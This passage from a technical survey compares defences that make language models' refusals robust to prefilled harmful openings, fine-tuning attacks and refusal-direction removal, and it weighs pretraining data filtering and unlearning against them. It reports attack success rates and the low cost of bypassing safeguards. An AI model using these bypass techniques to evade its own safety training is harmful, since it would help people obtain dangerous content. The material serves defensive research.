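Attackers may also care about the quality of the answers. Leaving GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning empty made the model highly vulnerable to prefills, but also lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 percentage points. An opening tailored to the model lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points. Qwen3-Next lost little or no accuracy with most prefills. Someone who needs careful reasoning might therefore prefer an edited copy of one model but find a prefill good enough for another.

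The objection that attackers can simply retrain the model is much weaker for closed models, because most users can't edit the weights. But the model may still have to continue a harmful partial response, which can come from an API prefill, a carefully worded request or repeated sampling. The same is true when people use an open model through someone else's server. If the provider also sells fine-tuning, attackers can use it to retrain the model, and each job cost about $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours in Murphy and colleagues' experiments. The provider can still screen the data and the finished model, though.

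## Training objectives that aim at both

A developer can try to train a model to be robust to both prefills and fine-tuning. Checking the result takes four measurements, because an attacker may use a prefill, fine-tuning, both or neither. As before, $x$ is a harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ is a harmful opening and $A(\theta)$ denotes the weights after fine-tuning.

| | Released weights | After fine-tuning |
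|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Refusal in ordinary use, $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ | Refusal that survives training, $p_{A(\theta)}(\cdot \mid x)$ |
| Prefilled request | Recovery from a harmful opening, $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, h_{\le k})$ | Recovery that survives training, $p_{A(\theta)}(\cdot \mid x, h_{\le k})$ |

Papers most often leave out the fourth cell, prefilled requests after fine-tuning. Researchers who study prefills usually don't test the model again after fine-tuning, and those who study fine-tuning usually test without prefills. Serious weaknesses can therefore go unnoticed. For example, Zhang and colleagues' recovery-trained Gemma model lost most of its resistance to prefills after brief fine-tuning on harmless data.

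The four results are not independent. An attacker who can prefill a response can also leave the prefill empty, so the best prefill attack on a fine-tuned model succeeds at least as often as direct requests do. A method that fails on direct requests after fine-tuning therefore also fails on prefilled responses after fine-tuning, which is the missing fourth measurement. That measurement matters most for methods that do well on the other three.

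### Recovery training followed by constrained fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues proposed a remedy for each threat and also tried them together. When the two are combined, the developer first gives the model recovery training, and whoever later fine-tunes it uses the constrained loss described earlier. A larger $\beta_t$ in that loss keeps the prediction at position $t$ closer to the original model's. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

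The table shows attack success on direct requests after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat with this loss, with and without a warm-up of the learning rate.

| Training data | Original, warm-up | Recovery-trained, warm-up | Original, no warm-up | Recovery-trained, no warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 4.6% | 5.2% | 29.1% | 9.4% |
| Identity shifting | 8.1% | 3.0% | 69.6% | 28.8% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 10.9% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 16.4% |
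| Dialogue summaries | 3.2% | 1.2% | 23.1% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 3.2% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that, with the warm-up, recovery training brought no consistent gain against the three attacks. It helped against identity shifting, but the differences for the other two attacks were about the size of the variation between repeated runs. On the harmless datasets, it removed most of the little harm that remained.

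Recovery training helped much more without the learning-rate warm-up. The constraint has no effect at the first step, because the model being trained still matches the original, so a few large early steps can do damage before the constraint has much effect. A recovery-trained model seems to withstand those steps better. But a provider that controls the loss also controls the learning rate, so it can use the warm-up.

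Before fine-tuning, prefills succeeded against the recovery-trained model at most 4.5% of the time. Qi and colleagues did not repeat the prefill test after fine-tuning, and there is reason to doubt that the rate would stay low. The constraint is strong only over the first five tokens, but the model learned to recover at positions up to 100. Only the very weak setting of 0.1 constrains its predictions after the fifth token.

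A more even constraint might do better. With $\beta_t = 0.5$ at every position, attack success on the original model after training on harmful examples was 7.2%, compared with 4.6% for the uneven setting. The model trained on mathematics solved 34.8% of its problems, compared with 37.4%. These small losses would be worth accepting if the even constraint preserves recovery. Rerunning the prefill test would show whether it does.

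None of this restrains a weight-holder, who can use the ordinary loss.

### Simulating more kinds of attack

For open weights, the developer has to anticipate attacks before release. TAR does so by simulating fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues designed ART, which simulates refusal-direction removal, as an addition to methods like TAR. It computes a refusal direction for every layer, tries removing each one, and trains against the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. If $\tilde\theta$ stands for the edited weights and $\mathrm{CE}$ for the average loss per token on a harmful answer $h$, ART minimises

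$$L_{\mathrm{ar}} = -\log\big(\mathrm{CE}_{\tilde\theta}(h \mid x) + \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Like TAR, it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. A second loss, with twice the weight, preserves the original model's acceptable answers.

Kuo and colleagues tested combinations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same fine-tuning attack as in their comparison of TAR and SEAM.

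| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of refusal-direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |

Combining TAR and ART roughly preserves the better of their two results in each column. ART alone gives no protection against fine-tuning, so the combination's protection there must come mainly from TAR, though the combination did slightly better than TAR alone. Stacking does not always work this well, since ART lost a good part of its effect against refusal-direction removal when applied on top of SEAM.

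A success rate of 43.0% is still high, especially since nine tenths of the attacker's data was harmless. It is also a minimum for the fourth cell, because an attacker who can add a prefill to the same fine-tuned model can also choose to leave it out.

The prefill results come from a different model, Gemma-3-1B, and a different judge. Adding ART reduced the success rate of one generic prefill from 16% to 2% for SEAM and from 4% to 1% for TAR. Prefills worked much better when Kuo and colleagues first removed the refusal direction. This combined attack succeeded 66% of the time against TAR alone and still succeeded 56% of the time against TAR and ART together.

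ART alone also raised the Gemma model's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 0% to 11%, so a general tendency to refuse may explain some of ART's effect on prefills. Adding ART to TAR lowered the rate from 13.5% to 5.0%, which makes that explanation less likely for the combination.

*INSEP* takes a different approach to edits. It tries to make the refusal direction hard for an attacker to find, by making harmful and harmless requests look alike along it. At each layer, the method projects the activations onto the estimated direction and measures how well the two groups separate:

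$$d = \frac{(\mu_H - \mu_B)^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_B^2},$$

where $\mu_H$ and $\sigma_H^2$ are the mean and variance for harmful requests, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are those for harmless ones. Training reduces $d$ as part of a larger objective,

$$L(\theta) = \lambda_d \frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)} + \lambda_r R(\theta) + \lambda_c C(\theta) + \lambda_p P(\theta).$$

$R$ preserves the model's refusals of harmful requests, and $C$ preserves its answers to harmless ones. $P$ trains the model to refuse even when its response begins by agreeing. At each step, the procedure draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and trains on the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart.

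Since the terms are separate, the researchers could retrain Qwen2.5-7B without one of them. On the table's harmfulness scale of 0 to 1, the undefended model scores 0.101 after a prefill and 0.801 after its refusal direction is removed.

| Objective | Prefill | Refusal-direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| Without the prefill term | 0.062 | 0.270 |
| Without the separation term | 0.010 | 0.381 |

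Dropping the prefill term nearly tripled the harm from prefills and raised the harm from refusal-direction removal fivefold. The separation term helped only against removal. The prefill scores are all low, however, because the generic openings used as prefills did little damage even to the undefended model.

Only one comparison supports the paper's claim that the prefill term is portable to other defences. Adding the term to ReFAT cut its harm score on prefills from 0.532 to 0.199, still about twice the undefended model's score. The paper has no version of ART without prefill training for comparison.

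*INSEP* leaves harmful fine-tuning out of its main benchmark and justifies this with a small test in an appendix. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, an undefended Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.727. With the new defence it scored 0.717, and with the six other defences it scored between 0.705 and 0.790. The paper concludes that such an attack does not distinguish between defences. A weaker attack might, since in the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, Booster withstood a small share of harmful data but not a full attack. Still, none of the defences in the appendix test gave useful protection against someone who holds the model's weights, and their good prefill scores before fine-tuning did not predict this.

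### Training on internal representations

Other methods train on the model's activations, in the hope of protecting something more basic than the wording of its refusals.

Circuit breaking is another name for representation rerouting, which turns activations on harmful text away from their original directions. If $a_\theta$ is such an activation and $a_{\theta_0}$ is the one the original model would have had for the same text, the method reduces

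$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(a_\theta, a_{\theta_0})\big).$$

A second loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. If a model trained this way starts a harmful answer, it tends to produce nonsense instead of a refusal.

In latent adversarial training, put simply, the simulated attacker looks for the small perturbation $\delta$ of the activations that makes a harmful answer $h$ most likely, and the model learns to give a refusal $r$ in spite of it:

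$$\min_\theta\; -\log p_\theta(r \mid x;\, \delta^*), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \log p_\theta(h \mid x;\, \delta).$$

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports that, with the search for $\delta^*$, each training update takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with one of each for recovery training.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combined recovery training with simulated removal of the refusal direction. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes the direction $\hat r$ once and then deletes it at random places while the model trains. For the activation $a_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$,

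$$a'_{\ell,t} = a_{\ell,t} - Q_\ell\, M_{\ell,t}\; \hat r\, \hat r^{\top} a_{\ell,t},$$

where $Q_\ell$ and $M_{\ell,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At their preferred $p = 0.5$, the deletion affects about a quarter of all combinations of layer and position. The model has to produce a refusal despite the deletion, and for some examples also after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

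The table shows attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in their tests. The row for direction removal alone is DeepRefusal without the harmful openings.

| Extra training | Prefill | Refusal-direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Recovery training | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Direction removal alone | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Circuit breaking | 0.6% | 1.2% |
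| Latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 91.0% |

Recovery training stopped the prefill attacks but did little against removal of the refusal direction. Training with the direction removed stopped that second attack but did little against prefills. Only combining them stopped both attacks, which is the clearest evidence that each part of the objective protects against the attack it simulates.

Circuit breaking seems to be an exception, since it did well in both columns without simulating either attack. But attack success rose from 1.2% to 48.0% when the attacker used a refusal direction estimated from the original model instead of the defended one. Under the same change, attack success against DeepRefusal stayed at 0.4%.

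Circuit breaking is also sensitive to its settings. At the default settings in the *INSEP* benchmark, it left Qwen2.5-7B about as vulnerable as before to prefills and to refusal-direction removal, so the training probably had hardly any effect. An automatic search for better settings raised its overall score from 0.459 to 0.763. It is unclear how much circuit breaking reduces a model's abilities. Xie and colleagues report that it lowered the Llama model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 75.4% to 42.8%. However, their table gives the Llama and Mistral models identical scores after circuit breaking, on both mathematics and general knowledge. These scores are much closer to Mistral's original ones, so one row is probably a copying error.

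The figures for refusal-direction removal are less certain than those for prefills. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tested DeepRefusal on the same Llama model and found that removing the usual direction succeeded 16.0% of the time, while removing a direction found by optimisation succeeded 37.5% of the time. With recovery training, the rates were lower, at 2.0% and 16.0%, which reverses the order in the table. However, the recovery-trained model answered only 26% of harmless requests that sound harmful, so it may have resisted the edit by refusing nearly everything.

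DeepRefusal has a similar trade-off. In a separate set of runs, Xie and colleagues varied $p$. Removing the refusal direction succeeded 73.5% of the time at $p = 0.3$, but only 3.3% at 0.5 and 0% at 0.7. Over the same range, wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 23.5% to 40.5%. A version that recomputed the direction during training failed against both attacks, which shows that including an attack in the training objective does not guarantee that the model will resist it. Prefills succeeded against this version 76.2% of the time, even though it had trained on harmful openings.

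Fail-closed alignment extends the idea from one direction to many. It finds a refusal direction, removes it, trains the model to refuse without it, and repeats this for ten rounds. In each round it removes every direction found so far. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, the altered activation is

$$a' = a - Q_k Q_k^{\top} a.$$

The aim is a model with several independent ways of refusing, so that an attack has to disable all of them. On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised attack success on harmful requests only from 0% to 1%, compared with a rise to 97% for a version trained by removing just the latest direction in each round. A new direction optimised against the finished model succeeded 17.0% of the time.

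Yet prefills of 5 to 25 tokens still succeeded against the same Llama-3-8B 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. Average prefill success across five models was still 21.7%, and Llama-3-8B alone accounts for about 17 of those percentage points. A model can therefore have many redundant refusal mechanisms and use none of them once it has started to answer.

This is close to the 83.7% that Xie and colleagues found on the same model after training with direction removal alone. In both cases the model learned to refuse from the first word of its response, with no harmful text before the refusal. Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training use complete harmful answers in training, so their losses also apply at positions deep inside those answers. That is probably why they protect against prefills even though their losses have no specific term for prefills.

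None of the four methods simulates fine-tuning, and Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude it. Other researchers have tested two of the methods against fine-tuning attacks, with poor results. Circuit breaking had the highest attack success rate after fine-tuning in the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, and latent adversarial training did slightly worse than no defence in the small test on Llama-3.2-1B.

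### Reading the harm signal with a probe

By contrast, the linear probe of Zhang and colleagues does not depend on the model refusing. If the probe detects harm, whoever runs the model stops the response. The probe kept working after both harmless and harmful fine-tuning, which makes it the only one of these approaches with a good measured result for prefilled requests after fine-tuning.

The probe probably keeps working because ordinary fine-tuning does little to erase the distinction between harmful and harmless text. Even training that targets this distinction can leave most of it in place. After *INSEP* training, the refusal direction ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 48.8% of the time, which is close to chance, but a different linear direction still ranked the harmful request higher 99.9% of the time.

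The same result implies that a fixed probe that read only the original refusal direction would have become useless, even though the model went on refusing as before. An operator who fine-tunes a model should therefore test the probe again afterwards and refit it if necessary.

A fine-tuning service can do this because customers choose only the data, while the provider runs both the training and the finished model. The probe can therefore make a service robust in all four cells, but anyone who has the model's weights can leave the probe out.

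### Whether one term can cover both

So far, gains have come mostly from adding one term to the training objective for each threat. Some terms also help against attacks they do not simulate. For example, the prefill term in *INSEP* helped against refusal-direction removal. But there is little evidence that terms designed for other attacks protect against fine-tuning on harmful data. Recovery training gave partial protection on Llama-2, and the methods that train on activations gave almost none. TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning of open weights, produced the clearest gains against that attack among the objectives tested here.

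Adding a term for each threat requires the developer to know the threats in advance. The terms can interfere with one another, as ART and SEAM seem to, and each may make the model refuse more harmless requests. Separate terms also don't train against attacks that combine fine-tuning with a prefill. If one term trains the released model to recover from prefills and another trains a fine-tuned copy to refuse directly, the fine-tuned copy may still fail to recover from a prefill.

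A term aimed at the fourth cell would apply both attacks to the same example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{A,\,(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log p_{A(\theta)}(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big].$$

One objective that aims at both is the recovery-training loss, measured on a copy of the model that a simulated attacker has already fine-tuned. With $k=0$ it covers direct requests, and if the set of attacks includes leaving the weights unchanged, it also covers the released model. DeepRefusal does something similar for a different pair of attacks, since some of its examples combine a harmful opening with a deleted refusal direction.

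None of these methods uses this loss, but adding it to TAR would be a small change. TAR already produces the fine-tuned copies and would only need recovery examples to evaluate them on. It might not work well, because TAR's refusal version still gave harmful answers to most direct requests after fine-tuning, and a copy that has lost its direct refusals is unlikely to recover from harmful openings. The experiment would at least show whether the two kinds of training help or hinder each other when they share one objective.

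## Removing the knowledge instead of guarding the refusal

The training objectives described so far leave harmful knowledge in the model and try to stop the model from using it. Prefills and short fine-tuning attacks both exploit this, because a few words of agreement or a handful of training steps can bring out knowledge the model already has but add very little. A model that never learned the harmful details should therefore withstand both attacks, because getting past its refusals would not reveal those details. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the main test of this idea, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to be of much help in making one even if it never refuses.

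The argument for removing knowledge is stronger for prefills than for fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes a model can supply the missing knowledge as training data, and with enough data and training the model will learn it. The realistic aim against fine-tuning is to make the attacker teach the model the subject, which should take much longer than removing its refusals.

### Pretraining without the harmful text

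In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to dangerous work but fairly harmless in itself.

The filter first flags any document that contains at least two of about 6,000 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from relevant scientific papers. A small classifier can then select which flagged documents to remove. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes everything flagged, or 8–9% of documents. The "weak" filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training but uses the classifier for the last 50 billion. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and all the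 models trained on the same number of tokens.

A model can easily beat random guessing on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random, and three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues therefore relied on the other 868 questions.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
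|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 answerable without the question | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

On the harder questions, filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. In a second format, where the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options, the filtered models scored close to chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, although EleutherAI mentions a slight drop in general knowledge with the strong filter.

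The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers from the field that the questions cover. Each attack made two passes through the papers, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model. For comparison, the researchers had also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, to the unfiltered model. That model returned to the unfiltered level after a little fine-tuning.

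The result was even clearer after similar fine-tuning on benign text from Wikipedia. The filtered models' scores did not change, while circuit breaking again failed quickly. Wikipedia articles could hardly have taught the model the answers, so the circuit-broken model must have already had the knowledge, while the filtered models had little to recover.

EleutherAI counts a filtered model as tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered model's. The filtered models would fail a stricter standard that required the attack to cause no increase in harmfulness. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run of the attack takes about ten hours on an H200 GPU and costs about $50. They conclude that someone who already had suitable data could undo the filter for under $100. O'Brien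 and colleagues suggest that good data would be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP questions and training sets cost over $200,000. But the training papers came from a public database, so getting data may be much less of an obstacle when the knowledge is already published.

### When the attacker supplies the knowledge

A filtered model can still use harmful information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of relevant papers, then tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

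Circuit breaking did better on this test because it disrupts a model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer. The combination also resisted two other attacks better than filtering alone, one using example questions with answers and the other adding optimised changes to the activations. But no defence withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied, because fine-tuning removes the effect of circuit breaking and the model can then use the abstract.

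How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model. Still, the model might explain a paper that the attacker could not understand alone. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their field better than novices, so a model without background knowledge might also use a search tool less well. They know of no direct test of this in large models. A model given a single abstract that contains the answer has a much easier task.

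### What this implies for prefills

O'Brien and colleagues did not test prefilled responses. Besides supplying abstracts, they tried two attacks through the prompt. One gave the model 16 example questions with answers, and the other added a string optimised to produce correct answers. Filtering made both attacks less successful. It did better than circuit breaking against the optimised string but worse against the examples.

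The case for prefill robustness therefore rests on an argument. Suppose the attacker wants a fact $K$. The response $Y$ can depend on $K$ only through the weights $\theta$, the request $x$ and the opening $h$. If $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, a standard result in information theory gives

$$I(K;Y) \le I(K;\, x,h) + I(K;\,\theta \mid x,h).$$

The first term is what the attacker's text reveals about the fact $K$, and the second is what the weights add. Refusal training leaves the second term large and tries to keep the model from using that information. Filtering shrinks the second term, which limits how much any prefill can extract. "Sure, here is" reveals nothing about $K$, so a filtered model that continues from it has to guess. The model may competently continue a prefill of several hundred tokens from real instructions, but most of the information then comes from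 the attacker.

The experiments fit this argument. The models had no formal instruction training, so they had no trained refusals to get past. To such a model, a request and the opening of a reply are consecutive pieces of text. An abstract in the prompt is therefore much like a prefill that contains the answer, and filtering failed in that case. Filtering worked when the question came without an abstract, which is like a prefill that contains nothing useful. However, the inequality covers only information, not how much work the model saves someone by organising or explaining what they already have.

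A filtered model could also fail the formal test of prefill robustness without giving any dangerous help. After an agreeable opening, it might write confident but wrong instructions, which a judge that doesn't check the facts would count as harmful. This makes the most relevant evidence hard to interpret. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes a passage from the GPT-OSS model card saying that OpenAI filtered the models' training data, particularly for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Yet GPT-OSS-120B failed on every request, mostly about weapons, when Struppek and colleagues prefilled its answers and left its reasoning empty. The filter may have missed the relevant knowledge, or some of the answers may have been wrong. Having experts check the answers would help distinguish these explanations, as would prefilling the public models of O'Brien and colleagues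 and scoring their answers for accuracy.

### Newer experiments and larger models

Experiments published in 2026 confirm that filtering removes knowledge, but their results differ on how hard it is to put back. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens. Hiding tokens preserved more biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge.

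The effect grew with model size. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Compared with undoing a leading method for removing knowledge after training, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning data, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

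Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add a step that actively works against the unwanted knowledge. They remove medical documents from the training data, then use some of them as negative examples. Every 50 steps, they pause ordinary pretraining and change the weights to make the medical text less likely. In its simplest form the change is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{med}}(\theta),$$

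where $L_{\mathrm{med}}$ is the usual loss on medical text, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ sets the strength. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers their models with about 1 billion parameters needed before they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Training | Tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
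| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

With suppression, recovering the knowledge required 20 times as much fine-tuning, and the models predicted general text almost as well as before. Suppression worked better in larger models, while the protection from document filtering alone did not increase with size. But every method failed within the attacks Glarou and Jaggi ran, and 2 million tokens is still very little training data.

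Document filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens here, while the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were still behind after 305 million. The two figures measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. The models, subjects and filters also differ, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much training it takes to undo a filter.

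Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more as the models grew, while performance on other proteins stayed almost the same. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins undid the effect of filtering for $47 to $79 of computing time. Larger models needed more fine-tuning, even as a share of the original training data. In Rathi and Radford's language models, that share fell with model size, so it is unclear how well filtering would resist fine-tuning in much larger models.

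None of these newer experiments used a language model as large as the 6.9-billion-parameter ones. Leading laboratories also publish little about their own filtering. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, told Fortune that companies keep the details of pretraining secret for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright. An exception is Anthropic's report *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Its filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without significantly reducing general abilities. The researchers left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

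### What filtering cannot remove

Many harmful requests need no special knowledge. A model that can write a polite letter can also write a threatening one, even if its training data contained no threats. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. Earlier studies found that such filtering can make a model easier to attack, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

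Filtering can't replace refusal training, but it may affect how well that training works. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer other requests. The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. But the model trained without medical documents refused other requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering whole documents may therefore make it harder to teach a model what to refuse.

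Dangerous knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge in some fields. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked for broad scientific domains but less well for narrower topics, and that its value for cybersecurity is uncertain because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for GPT-OSS. The details of the filter matter too. In tests by Chen and colleagues, adding a second classifier that had looked more accurate on artificial examples slightly increased the model's knowledge of weapons.

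A more capable model might work out what the filter removed by combining harmless facts from chemistry and biology, or by learning a subject from the few documents that the filter missed. In the inequality above, $I(K;\theta \mid x,h)$ would then be large even if no training document stated the fact. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might therefore become less effective in sufficiently large models. In their results, the benefit grew with model size, but only up to 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models have.

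Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't protect a model that already exists. A developer who finds a gap in the filter may have to retrain the model from scratch.

### Unlearning after pretraining

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, which would avoid retraining it. Rathi and Radford used representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) for comparison. RMU pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction and keeps them the same on other text. Before an attack, an unlearned model can score even lower on the unwanted subject than a filtered one. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model with both filtering and RMU did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering and suppression, but regained its medical knowledge with far less fine-tuning.

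*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives good reason to think that unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge. Fine-tuning on a few samples of the unlearned material, or of related material, fully restored the models' knowledge of it. Models that had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity also recovered their knowledge of one after fine-tuning on the other. Cybersecurity text can't teach a model biology, so the biology must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the unlearned knowledge.

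Existing tests of unlearning with prefills don't directly show whether a short opening releases hidden knowledge. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a prefill attack that places 15 or 20 tokens of the correct answer before the user's question. Such an attack supplies part of the knowledge it tests for, so an opening that only expresses agreement would be a better test.

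Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistant methods for much longer, or during pretraining. The suppression results support running them during pretraining, although so far only in small models.

### Giving the attacker wrong answers

A developer could also give a model false knowledge in place of the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then added the results to the last stage of pretraining. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

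In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) instead trains a model to mislead people only after they have removed its refusals. Training simulates removing the refusal direction, and in that state the model learns to answer dangerous requests fluently but with a critical element wrong. Other parts of the objective preserve the unaltered model's refusals and ordinary answers.

To check that the behaviour depends on the attack, Russinovich first trained Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker phrase. When training included the simulated attack, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of responses before refusal removal and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

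Seven of the eight models in the main experiment met the criteria set in advance. After an attack removed these models' refusals, a judge found fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of their answers to new dangerous requests, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the undefended models after the same attack. The aim is to make the model's answers too unreliable to act on, since the attacker can't easily tell which ones are wrong.

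Repeated sampling weakens this protection. By combining the most common elements of 64 answers, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested requests to Qwen3-14B, and for a considerably larger share on some other models. An attacker who could check every element would have succeeded on 41.7% of the requests to Qwen3-14B. The defence also fails if the original model is public, and it does not protect against attackers who fine-tune on answers they know to be correct. Russinovich notes that safe use would need better control over the false answers, because a wrong procedure can also be dangerous.

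The defence is not meant to stop attacks on the unaltered model. Its training keeps the released model close to the original, so a prefill that gets past the refusal should still obtain the original model's answer, with no added errors. Filtering avoids this weakness because the knowledge is missing whether or not anyone has removed the refusals.
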